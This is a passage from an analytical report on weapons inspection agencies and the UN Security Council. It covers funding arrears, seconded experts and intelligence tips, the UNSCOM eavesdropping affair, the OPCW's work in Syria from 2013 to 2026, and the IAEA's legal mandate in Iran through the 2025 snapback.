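The argument for using a regular budget depends on states paying their shares, and in 2025 and 2026 several large contributors paid late or not at all. In October 2025 the UN risked ending the year with a cash deficit, and Secretary-General António Guterres had outlined cuts of $577 million to his budget proposal (United Nations' *Speakers Suggest Delaying Credit Returns, Call Out United States' Payment Defaults* (2025)). By 30 April 2026, members owed the regular budget about $2.8 billion (United Nations, 2026). The head of UN management, Catherine Pollard, warned in May that the cash would run out in mid-August.

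The General Assembly gave the UN some relief on 30 June by changing a rule that had obliged it to return unspent funds to its members, even money they had never paid in (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reports that the United States planned to pay that amount towards its debt. On 30 September it still owed $4.26 billion, $1.31 billion of it for the regular budget and the rest for peacekeeping, according to a congressional study summarised in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The UN's whole regular budget for the year was $3.45 billion.

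The IAEA has a similar problem with the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of its annual budget and have increasingly paid late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. It could not rely on donations instead, as voluntary cash contributions fell by 11.4 per cent in 2024. Assessed dues that year came to €423.3 million, out of total revenue of €724.1 million.

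Unpaid dues now threaten the OPCW's work in Syria. The agency's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 23 November 2026 that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, attributes the shortfall largely to the United States and reports that the agency may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. A government may fail to pay even for work that serves its interests. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that the State Department had identified the two agencies facing cuts as directly advancing American security.

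Assessed dues still have one advantage over voluntary contributions. A state that misses its dues owes the money and may eventually lose its vote, whereas a donor can stop giving without incurring a debt.

### A worked budget

The numbers in this example are invented. The Council asks an agency to monitor sites in one country for a year. The agency needs €6 million for a field office, security and medical evacuation, however many inspections it makes. It plans 140 inspections at €100,000 each, which adds €14 million, for a total of €20 million. One large donor, State A, contributes in three ways.

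| Source (invented figures, € million) | Total | From State A |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's regular budget | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| Voluntary cash in a trust fund | 10.00 | 6.00 |
| Lent aircraft, equipment and staff, at market value | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| **All sources** | **20.00** | **11.25** |

State A pays a quarter of the regular budget, the share most people would quote, but it provides 56 per cent of the task's resources. If it withdraws everything at the start of the year, the agency has €8.75 million left. Because fixed costs take €6 million of that, only €2.75 million remains for inspections. That pays for 27 inspections, 81 per cent fewer than with full funding.

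Replacing State A's contribution costs €11.25 million over a full year, so a reserve of €5 million would keep the work at full pace for a little over five months. A limit on any one donor's share would protect the task more. If State A could supply no more than 30 per cent of the task, counting all three sources together, its withdrawal would leave €14 million, enough for 80 inspections. However, the other members would have to find another €5.25 million before the work starts, and they may refuse.

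The example assumes that the agency can replace lent equipment at market value, but sometimes no one else has the right aircraft or laboratory. State A might also influence the agency without withdrawing its support, for example by paying late just before an important report.

### Employees and lent experts

An agency's own inspectors know its procedures, answer to its Director General and expect to keep working there. But there are few of them, and they also have ordinary inspections to do. Everyone the OPCW sent to Syria was a volunteer, and Trapp found that routine work elsewhere was delayed or cancelled because of the mission. The OPCW hired temporary inspectors to fill the gaps, along with lawyers and procurement specialists, but there were few suitable people. By the end of 2015 many of the staff who had run the mission had left, taking their experience with them.

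Governments can lend experts faster than an agency can hire them, and with rarer skills. More than a thousand people from over 40 countries served on the inspection teams in Iraq. Lending also helps an agency with no cash, because the home government usually keeps paying the salary. But a lent expert has a career to return to and an employer who may want to know what the expert has seen. This became a problem as early as the sixth inspection, in 1991, when inspectors telephoned the State Department.

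For nuclear weapons, the choice of inspectors is narrower still. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have promised not to help others build nuclear weapons, and the other parties have promised not to seek such help. An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons who studies a working design could take home the knowledge the treaty is meant to contain. The safest people to send are those who already know how the weapons work, and most of them have worked for one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

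The Action Team had to deal with weapons design. The documents Iraq handed over after August 1995 included an optical disc that appeared to hold all its main programme's reports on turning enriched uranium into a weapon. They also included drawings of the explosive lenses that would compress the core. Iraq insisted that it had never made engineering drawings of a complete weapon or a realistic model of one. The team found this hard to believe but, according to Dillon and Baute, came to treat it as minor because it was assuming Iraq had the know-how anyway.

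A judgement like that is hard for an outsider to check. The five states with the necessary experts are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so the governments with the most influence over a task may also supply the only people able to interpret its most sensitive evidence. An agency can reduce this risk by having specialists from rival weapon states examine the same papers separately. It can also hire former weapons scientists onto its own staff, although they will be few and their old governments may restrict what they can discuss.

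### How tips from states reach inspectors

A government with useful intelligence decides how much to release, often removing anything that would reveal how it got the information. It then briefs a few officials at the agency or hands over photographs. The agency compares the tip with the inspected state's declarations, its own inspection records and other images before sending a team, preferably without notice. The agency can use the tip to decide where to look, but it should report only what its inspectors found there.

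Inspectors need intelligence from states because they cannot search a whole country. But states choose what to share, so an agency that relies on their tips may look hardest at the enemies of the best-informed governments. Tips can also be false, like the forged Niger documents, or send inspectors to sites where they find nothing. In June 2003 Hans Blix told the BBC that his UNMOVIC inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence services had recommended, and that none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

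Agencies have found it easier to check information as they have acquired their own sources. The OPCW first used satellite images in 2011, for Libya, and built up its ability to interpret them with help from the UN's satellite centre and the European Union. Before Syria declared its weapons, the agency was also collecting published information that it could later compare with what Syria and other governments said. Public sources might also have helped in Iraq, where Dillon and Baute believe press reports from the late 1980s should already have raised suspicions about the nuclear programme.

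Satellite images cannot replace inspectors. After the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA used commercial images to assess the damage to Iran's nuclear sites, but it could not determine from them where the enriched uranium was.

### Spying through UNSCOM

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In November 1997 its foreign minister alleged on television that Scott Ritter, a former US Marine on UNSCOM's staff, had been needlessly searching presidential sites for missiles. A member of the House of Lords asked the British government about the allegation (Hansard 1997). Ritter resigned in August 1998, complaining that Washington and the Council no longer supported serious inspections. He then spoke publicly about UNSCOM's close work with Israeli intelligence.

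In January 1999, a few weeks after the American and British air strikes, American officials told The New York Times that US spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. On 2 March The Washington Post reported that for three years the United States had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM. American technicians had hidden antennas in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras.

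UNSCOM had also run its own eavesdropping operation, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. This was risky, but it served the task the Council had given UNSCOM. The hidden antennas, however, collected military information for one state, which was bombing Iraq by the end of 1998. Even if UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about the antennas, they could not assure Iraq that UNSCOM's equipment was safe.

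These reports gave Iraq evidence for an accusation that the UN had been able to dismiss as propaganda. They also weakened UNSCOM in the Council, where Russia, China and France already wanted a different approach. They did not prove that UNSCOM's weapons findings were false, and Iraq had obstructed inspections for years before the activities they described began. The published accounts concerned UNSCOM, not the IAEA, but the Action Team had shared UNSCOM's support services and could not easily have known what else was in the equipment.

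When UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM, the inspectors became UN employees, and the oil revenue paid their salaries. Blix welcomed intelligence from governments but insisted on giving nothing in return. He probably received fewer tips as a result, since intelligence services like to trade. The rule was still sound, and lent equipment needs an equally strict one. The agency's own technicians should be free to open any device before it goes into the field, and to leave behind any that its owner will not let them open.

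## Letting the agency decide first: the OPCW in Syria

In Syria, unlike in Iraq, the agency's governing board adopted a plan before the Security Council acted. This gave the OPCW more control over its work, although two governments had agreed on the main terms before either body met.

### Thirteen days in September 2013

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes on Syria. The Syrian government had denied having chemical weapons. On 12 September it told the UN that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, and on 14 September it deposited the papers to join. The same day, John Kerry, the US secretary of state, and Sergei Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, agreed in Geneva on how to get rid of the weapons.

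The United States and Russia set out their agreement in the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). They would draft a decision for the OPCW's Executive Council, then seek a Security Council resolution that "reinforces" it. They listed ten principles for the OPCW decision, including three target dates. By November, inspectors would finish their first visits to declared sites, and Syria would destroy its equipment for making chemical weapons and filling munitions. All other chemical weapons material and equipment would be eliminated by the middle of 2014.

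The OPCW's Executive Council was due to meet at 10 p.m. on 27 September, according to The Trench's *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction*. The Security Council met at 8.15 p.m. in New York, by then early on 28 September in The Hague. Its draft resolution already included the OPCW's decision as an annex, and it adopted the draft unanimously as Resolution 2118.

The Executive Council could act without the Security Council's permission. Under the Convention, a state that joins after 2007 must destroy its chemical weapons as soon as possible, and the Executive Council determines the "order of destruction and procedures for stringent verification". The IAEA's Board had no such power over a weapons programme in 1991.

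The OPCW Executive Council's decision *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) gave Syria seven days to supply more detail on its stocks and thirty days to file a full declaration. Syria had to let inspectors into "any and all sites". The secretariat had to start inspections by 1 October and could rehire inspectors who had recently left. If the Director-General reported a delay or a lack of cooperation, the Executive Council would meet within 24 hours to consider whether to inform the Security Council.

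The decision also let any member state name an undeclared site that it believed had been part of the weapons programme. The secretariat then had to inspect the site as soon as possible, unless the Director-General found this unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. Governments could therefore take intelligence straight to the agency, which could inspect the site without approval from any UN body.

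| Question | IAEA in Iraq, 1991 | OPCW in Syria, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopted the terms? | The Security Council | The Executive Council, from a US–Russian draft |
| Who chose undeclared sites? | UNSCOM | Member states proposed them; the Director-General could decline |
| What did the governing board do? | It received copies of reports to the Security Council | It received monthly reports and could meet within 24 hours |
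| Who provided transport and security? | Mainly UNSCOM | The UN, under a joint plan |

### What the Security Council added

In Resolution 2118, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013), the Security Council decided that Syria "shall comply with all aspects" of the OPCW's decision. Breaking the agency's terms would now also breach Syria's obligations under the UN Charter. This mattered because some of the terms were new. The Convention does not normally let inspectors enter any site they like, and Syria did not become a full party until 14 October. Syria's lawyers could hardly have disputed the Security Council's power to demand so much, though they might have disputed that of the OPCW's Executive Council.

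The Security Council also did several things the OPCW could not. It ordered "all parties in Syria" to cooperate, including rebel groups that could never join the Convention. It gave inspectors access to individuals as well as places. And it authorised UN members to acquire, transport and destroy Syria's weapons. The Convention forbids its parties to acquire or transfer chemical weapons, so without this authorisation a foreign ship could not have taken them on board without legal risk.

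Enforcement was weaker. The Security Council decided that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply, but choosing them would take another vote, which Russia could veto. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2013) records Lavrov saying that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and that any violation would have to be "100 per cent proved". Kerry stressed that it was legally binding. Both were right, since the Council can bind a state without agreeing on what will happen if it disobeys.

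### The objection that two powers had settled the terms

The OPCW's members had little left to decide by the time they met. The deadlines and the right to inspect any site in their decision are almost the same as those in the Geneva framework. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, published the draft decision before the meeting.

Some members of the Security Council had a similar complaint. Guatemala's foreign minister, Fernando Carrera, said his country would have preferred "a greater opportunity to participate" in writing the resolution. Argentina's foreign minister, Héctor Timerman, said the resolution did reflect other members' concerns and proposals, and that this had persuaded Argentina to sponsor it.

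Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, said in the *Director-General's Statement on Executive Council Decision on Destruction of Syria Chemical Weapons* (2013) that the framework had given the Executive Council a credible basis for acting, and that the two powers had then worked with other delegations to reach consensus. It is also hard to see how 41 states could have produced a plan in thirteen days without a draft to work from.

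Neither point shows that the members were free to refuse. Voting against the plan would have meant voting against the main alternative to air strikes. The framework's principles do not include the OPCW's discretion over sites or the 24-hour meetings, but the same two governments prepared the draft decision, so these additions are poor evidence that smaller states changed much. The OPCW gained more influence over how the task was run than over its terms.

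The great-power deal also had benefits. Lawyers could have argued for months about whether the work rested mainly on the Convention or on the decisions of the two councils. Trapp concludes in his 2015 study for the OPCW that political support for the mission stayed firm enough to prevent such disputes.

The timetable is easier to criticise. Two governments chose dates that others would have to meet in the middle of a civil war. On 27 September the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, called the deadlines "ambitious but realistic". Ten days later, in a letter the UN circulated, he wrote that the deadlines for the destruction phase would be "ambitious under the most peaceful and benign of circumstances".

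### The Joint Mission, October 2013 to September 2014

Ban's letter proposed a joint mission of the OPCW and the UN. The Security Council authorised it on 11 October, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *UN Security Council Documents*, and it formally began five days later. An advance team of 19 OPCW and 16 UN staff was already in Damascus. Two mortar rounds had landed near the team's hotel a few hours before the team arrived.

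Ban planned three phases. In the first, the mission would set up in Damascus and go through Syria's first disclosures with the government. In the second, which ran to 1 November, inspectors would visit the production and storage sites and watch Syria destroy its equipment. The third would last eight months and deal with the chemicals, which he put at about 1,000 tonnes.

The OPCW was the "lead technical agency". It discussed the declaration with Syria, inspected the sites and verified destruction. The UN arranged security, transport and communications, and dealt with opposition groups as well as the government. Most of the UN's support staff worked from Cyprus to minimise the number of people in danger. Syria was responsible for destroying the weapons, with help from other states. Neither organisation had a mandate to destroy them.

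The Special Coordinator, Sigrid Kaag, answered to both Ban and Üzümcü, which could have left her with conflicting orders or let Syria play one organisation off against the other. The arrangement seems to have worked because each organisation kept to its own part. Üzümcü directed the technical side through a small Core Group in The Hague, which spoke to the field teams by telephone every day. Kaag coordinated the mission, but the inspectors still took technical direction from the OPCW. UNSCOM had gone beyond coordination in Iraq, where its chairman spoke publicly for an IAEA team during a standoff.

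On 6 October, as inspectors watched, Syrian workers began using cutting torches and angle grinders on missile warheads, bombs and mixing equipment. By 1 November they had disabled all the declared production and filling equipment.

Removing the chemicals was much slower. On 15 November the Executive Council decided that most of them should leave Syria. A month later Üzümcü submitted a plan for Syria to truck them from twelve storage sites to the port of Latakia, using packing materials and vehicles from Russia, the United States and China. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships would collect them there. Seven countries provided naval escorts. The ships took mustard agent and DF, an ingredient of sarin, to the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, where crews moved them to the US ship Cape Ray. Plants in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States dealt with the other chemicals and the waste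 from the Cape Ray.

The first load reached Latakia on 7 January 2014. By late March, Syria had sent out about half of the chemicals due to leave the country, and by late April 92 per cent. Shipments then stopped for two months because, Syria said, it could not reach the last storage site. The twentieth and final delivery reached the port on 22 and 23 June. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014) put this last load at 7.2 per cent of the declared material.

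| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors start work | 1 October 2013 | On time |
| Syria files its full declaration | 27 October 2013 | Filed on 23 October, then amended repeatedly |
| Syria disables production and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | On time |
| Highest-priority chemicals destroyed | 31 March 2014 | August 2014 |
| All declared material eliminated | 30 June 2014 | Last chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014; the last were destroyed in January 2016 |

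Syria had declared 1,328 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, according to Fox News' *Global watchdog waste from destruction at sea of Syrian chemical weapons*. The Cape Ray finished destroying its share on 18 August 2014. When the Joint Mission closed on 30 September, states had destroyed about 98 per cent of the declared chemicals. The last of these, some 75 cylinders of corrosive hydrogen fluoride, went to a plant in Texas. NDTV blames the delays on both the Syrian government's stalling and the civil war. Because Syria controlled the roads, outsiders had difficulty telling how much of the delay each had caused.

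The OPCW stayed in Syria after the Joint Mission ended. Twelve production facilities remained, seven of them aircraft hangars and five underground, and the UN's project services office took over the practical support. The OPCW eventually verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

Each month the Director-General reported to the Executive Council on Syria's progress, the secretariat's activities and any need for more money or staff. The Secretary-General forwarded the reports to the Security Council. The first is dated 25 October 2013, and the OPCW (2025) was still sending them in August 2025, when Syria had a different government. The two councils therefore worked from the same reports, and neither had a right to approve them first.

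### The problems that Trapp found

Trapp's study mainly reflects the OPCW's view of its own work. Fifty-four current and former staff members answered a questionnaire, he interviewed 33, and the secretariat commented on his draft. He calls the mission a success, so his criticisms deserve attention.

He found that the two councils had set demanding goals without a detailed plan for reaching them. Sixteen years of routine inspections had given the OPCW habits that did not suit a war, and its contingency plans were largely theoretical. However, the secretariat had begun working on possible Syrian scenarios in 2012, and some of its staff had just helped the UN investigate the Ghouta attack.

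The Core Group allowed Üzümcü to act quickly, but it excluded much of the secretariat. Trapp warns that a group like this can improvise too much, leave roles unclear and come to value its own cohesion over solving problems. Team leaders in the field chose many of their own people at short notice, and teams often went without the usual briefings. The staff managed, but Trapp thinks the OPCW was relying on a few very capable people. By the end of 2015 they were showing signs of fatigue.

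The inspectors also had to write for diplomats, which few of them had done before. Trapp thought a small reporting unit in the field would have produced clearer accounts. The UN and the OPCW had different policies on publicity, and the OPCW sometimes had trouble explaining its own part in the mission. It was slow to answer environmental groups around the Mediterranean that were worried about chemicals being destroyed at sea.

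The war and the need for speed changed how inspectors worked. Where they could not reach a site, they used sealed cameras that recorded their own position by satellite. They did some quick screening of the chemicals at the port but postponed laboratory analysis until the cargo had left Syria. The OPCW concluded from inspection records, shipping documents and measurements at the destruction plants that nobody had diverted the declared material. Trapp accepts this conclusion, and the chain of evidence looks sound.

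The larger doubt was about what Syria had not declared. The OPCW helped Syria with its declaration in October 2013, then turned to removing the chemicals. It did not send a team of experts to examine the declaration systematically until April 2014. Trapp acknowledges that this team, later called the Declaration Assessment Team, should arguably have started at once, but says circumstances required other priorities. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a war zone on that timetable meant that, for months, few people checked Syria's declaration. This was probably the right choice, because the known stocks were the more urgent danger.

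### Libya, 2016

The two councils acted in the same order for Libya less than three years later, although the Executive Council had said that its Syrian decision "does not create any precedent". Libya had joined the Convention in 2004 and still had about 500 tonnes of chemicals for making weapons. It feared armed groups might seize them and asked for help in destroying them abroad. On 20 July 2016 the Executive Council asked the Director-General to help Libya revise its destruction plan. Two days later the Security Council endorsed this decision in Resolution 2298 and, as in Syria, authorised other states to remove the chemicals. A Danish ship took them away at the end of August, and a German plant destroyed them. This case was much easier because Libya wanted the chemicals gone and had already declared them.

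### Finding out who used chemical weapons

Attacks continued in Syria while the Joint Mission was at work. In 2014 Üzümcü set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to say who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that an attack had happened, or probably had.

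The Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks, three with chlorine and one with sarin, and the Islamic State group for two with mustard agent. The sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killed dozens of people. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited the town and had relied on evidence from the government's opponents. It vetoed an extension of their mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before they reported on Khan Shaykhun, and vetoed two more in November. The mandate then ran out, but the Fact-Finding Mission continued because it belonged to the OPCW.

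In June 2018 Britain and other states called a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties. It voted 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds majority, to have the secretariat identify the perpetrators itself. The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team to take cases that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not reported on and in which the Fact-Finding Mission had established use or likely use.

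Russia argued that the Conference had no power to do this. The Convention asks inspectors to establish whether someone has used chemical weapons, and Russia held that only the Security Council could assign blame. In Russia's view, the members had in effect amended the Convention without following its amendment procedure, under which a single vote against defeats a proposal. Russia also warned that assigning blame would turn a technical agency into a political one.

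The decision's supporters replied that the Conference may take up any matter within the scope of the Convention and must promote the Convention's purpose of ridding the world of chemical weapons. The Convention's verification annex also requires investigators to report any findings that might help identify the origin of a weapon. The members built on that rule, and according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021), the team identifies perpetrators by reporting information "potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

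The reply is the stronger argument, though by less than the vote suggests. Reporting where a weapon came from is not quite the same as naming the commander or air force that used it, and the Convention's drafters did not provide for a standing team to do that. But a finding of responsibility is not a punishment, and the Security Council kept all its powers to impose sanctions or authorise force. The Council also has no monopoly on investigation, since the UN's inquiry into Ghouta rested on a 1987 General Assembly resolution.

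Russia was right that the change would make the OPCW more divided. The organisation had usually worked by consensus, but it now decided its most important Syrian questions by vote. In April 2020 the new team concluded that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any weapons it still had, and to resolve the questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote.

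Syria could still obstruct the inspectors. In 2021 it refused a visa to one member of the Declaration Assessment Team, who had worked in the country many times over seven years. The secretariat replied that Syria had no right to choose the OPCW's experts and declined to send the team without that person. This protected the secretariat's control over staff, but the team did not go. Twice that year, visa delays left the OPCW's office in Damascus without an OPCW officer.

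The secretariat's requests for information were no more successful. Syria reported that an attack on a military site in June 2021 had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the 2018 chemical attack on Douma. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders about 60 kilometres from that site. Three years later the secretariat was still waiting for Syria to explain the move, according to the OPCW's 129th monthly report, which Guterres (2024) forwarded to the Security Council in *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*. Samples from two declared sites had also contained chemicals that Syria could not convincingly explain. The OPCW still did not consider Syria's declaration "accurate and complete".

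Resolution 2118 required Syria to accept the OPCW's chosen personnel, so the visa refusal breached a Security Council decision. The Council never imposed the Chapter VII measures it had promised. After the Council divided, the OPCW could still investigate and report, but it could not force Syria to admit its inspectors.

### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to help the OPCW resolve the old questions. The OPCW has again had a presence in Syria since October 2025. In May 2026 its inspectors visited several high-priority sites that Assad's government had never declared. They found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). In 2013 Syria had claimed to have chemical weapons at only 26 locations.

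Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs found were of the types used in the attacks at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. This supports the earlier investigators, although a matching type of bomb cannot show who ordered a particular attack. It also shows that the secretariat was right to keep questioning the declaration for more than a decade. As in Iraq in 1995, the inspectors got the missing evidence only after a political break inside the country.

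In August 2026 an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs. They were the first chemical munitions the OPCW had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Inspectors class such bombs as unfilled munitions, so destroying them removed a means of delivering a chemical agent but none of the agent itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council in September that Syria had found another production facility and a previously unknown chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW is also working through 34 sealed boxes of documents from the new government, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*.

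The OPCW's members restored Syria's rights in July 2026, before this work was finished. The 2021 decision had required Syria to first declare all its weapons and resolve every question about its first declaration. The members had set those conditions for a government that was hiding its programme. The new government was showing inspectors where to look, and had more reason to continue if it could vote on what happened next.

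## Adding Council requests to existing inspection rights: the IAEA in Iran

When the Security Council first asked the IAEA for help with Iran, in 2006, the agency was already inspecting sites there under a safeguards agreement more than thirty years old. The Council added its requests to these inspections, so it did not need to send its own inspectors. On a single visit to an enrichment plant, IAEA inspectors could check both whether Iran had diverted nuclear material and whether it had obeyed the Council. This saved time and money, but it also meant that when governments disagreed over the Council's resolutions, the dispute affected inspections that did not depend on them.

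### What the safeguards agreement already allowed

Under the safeguards agreement, Iran has to give the IAEA design information for its facilities and accounts of its nuclear material, and let inspectors in to check both. According to Director General Rafael Grossi's report of 27 February 2026, this covered 22 declared facilities and one smaller location. The agreement does not limit how much uranium Iran may enrich, or to what level, as long as Iran declares the material and inspectors can measure it. The agency aims to notice within a month if roughly enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb has gone missing.

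Modified Code 3.1, a rule attached to the agreement, requires Iran to give the IAEA the design of a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older rule, Iran could wait until six months before nuclear material arrived. Iran accepted the newer rule in 2003 but stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot drop the rule unilaterally, because Article 39 of the agreement requires both sides to consent to a change.

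The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, binds Iran less firmly. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying both it and the design rule on the same day in 2021.

### What the Council added, 2006–2010

The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. In July the Council adopted Resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research, and asked the Director General to report by the end of August on whether it had done so. Iran had not, and in December the Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1737. The new resolution extended the suspension to heavy-water projects, which can lead to plutonium, and required Iran to give the IAEA whatever access the agency requested to verify the suspension. The Director General had to report to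 the Board and the Council in parallel within 60 days. The resolution also set up a committee on Iran, made up of Council members, according to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*.

Resolutions 1747 (2007) and 1803 (2008) added sanctions and reporting deadlines, and Resolution 1835 (2008) repeated the earlier demands. In Resolution 1929 (2010), the last of the series, the Council required Iran to apply modified Code 3.1 and to give the IAEA access to any sites, equipment, people and documents it requested for its inquiry into possible weapons work. It only "called upon" Iran to follow the Additional Protocol.

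For years, inspectors who visited the enrichment plant at Natanz under the safeguards agreement could see the centrifuges running, and the Director General reported that Iran had not suspended enrichment. Confirming that Iran had stopped would have been much harder, because the agency would have needed to see the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Those workshops hold no nuclear material and so lie outside routine inspections.

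Grossi's February 2026 report shows how answers to the Council's questions depend on ordinary inspections. His inspectors had been to the Tehran research reactor and an isotope plant, so he could report that neither was reprocessing spent fuel as of late December 2025, but he could not tell the Council whether Iran had suspended enrichment because they had not been to any enrichment plant. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) notes that Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped because of the bomb damage. Iran may therefore have been doing what the Council demanded while refusing to let anyone confirm it.

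### Whether the Council widened the agency's authority

Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, argued in essays from 2011 onwards and in his book *Iran's Nuclear Program and International Law* (2016) that the IAEA had exceeded its mandate in Iran. He reasoned that an international organisation has only the powers its members and the inspected state have given it. Iran's safeguards agreement is about nuclear material, and its stated purpose is to verify that none goes into weapons. Joyner concluded that the agency could check whether Iran's declarations were correct, but that without the Additional Protocol it had no general mandate to certify that they were complete. In his view, the agreement did not cover research on detonators or missile warheads if it involved no nuclear material.

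On this reasoning, the Council's resolutions do not fill the gap, because the Council can order Iran to open a building but cannot amend the treaty of an organisation it did not create.

David Albright, Olli Heinonen and Orde Kittrie answered this argument in *Understanding the IAEA's Mandate in Iran* (2012). Albright runs a research institute on nuclear weapons, Heinonen had been the IAEA's head of safeguards, and Kittrie is a law professor. Article 2 of the safeguards agreement gives the agency the right and the duty to apply safeguards to "all" nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities, which they argued includes material Iran has not declared. The IAEA's Board had taken the same position in the early 1990s, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. The paper also relied on the Council's resolutions, which obliged Iran to cooperate with the agency on questions about possible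 weapons work.

Joyner's critics have the better argument about undeclared material. A safeguards agreement that covered only what a state chose to declare would be of little use, and the Board has read the agreements as covering undeclared material for more than thirty years. Joyner's argument is stronger on weapons research that involves no nuclear material. The safeguards agreement gives the IAEA no clear right to see notes on explosives, so the demand for them rested largely on the Council's requests.

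The Council widened Iran's duties rather than the IAEA's powers. The agency could use the resulting access because its 1957 agreement with the United Nations obliged it to assist the Council and its own Board had approved the work. If the Council's resolutions were no longer in force, the agency would lose its basis for verifying a suspension of enrichment, but it could still ask about undeclared uranium.

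### Verifying a political deal

The 2015 nuclear deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty. *Security Council Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and urged its full implementation, but did not directly order Iran to keep within the deal's limits. The Council asked the Director General to carry out "the necessary verification and monitoring" for as long as Iran's commitments lasted. He was to update the Board regularly and, as appropriate, the Council in parallel. He could also report at any time if he had reasonable grounds to think something was wrong.

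The Council gave one of these reports an unusual legal effect. Once it received the IAEA's confirmation that Iran had taken the first steps required by an annex to the deal, the earlier resolutions ended without another vote. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, delivered the report in January 2016. This arrangement was a great improvement on Iraq in 1998, when the Council had made progress depend on answers to "all" of the IAEA's questions. Iran had a list of physical actions to complete, and no permanent member could keep the sanctions in place by pointing to a remaining doubt.

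The Council did not give the agency the same role in bringing sanctions back. Any state in the deal could start a snapback by complaining of "significant non-performance", and the IAEA did not have to confirm the complaint.

The Board separately authorised the verification in August 2015. On 15 December it adopted by consensus resolution GOV/2015/72, which closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work and made verification of the deal a separate item on its agenda. The Board would keep the item until ten years after the deal's adoption day, or until the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, if that came sooner. The ten years ended on 18 October 2025.

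| Subject | Safeguards agreement | Council resolutions, 2006–2010 | Nuclear deal, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Allowed if declared and inspected | Must stop | Allowed within limits |
| Heavy-water reactor at Arak | Allowed if declared and inspected | Work must stop | Iran rebuilds it to an agreed design |
| Early design information | Required by modified Code 3.1 | Required | Iran promised to provide it |
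| Additional Protocol | Separate agreement that Iran has not ratified | Council called on Iran to follow and ratify it | Iran applied it provisionally |
| Centrifuge workshops | No routine access | Access on request, to verify suspension | Regular monitoring |
| Who receives reports | The Board | The Board and the Council | The Board and the Council |

Most of the extra access under the deal depended on Iran's continued consent. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. Inspectors could no longer monitor the centrifuge workshops, and the agency still does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. But ordinary safeguards inspections continued until the bombing of June 2025. In July 2026, Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, stressed to the Security Council the importance of the older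 safeguards agreement, which she described in *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue* as the instrument that had also enabled the IAEA's other monitoring.

### Snapback and the argument over 18 October 2025

Britain, France and Germany complained to the Security Council about Iran on 28 August 2025. Under Resolution 2231, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. That required nine votes and no veto, so any one permanent member could bring the sanctions back. The drafters had thus avoided the usual problem that Russia or China could veto new sanctions on Iran.

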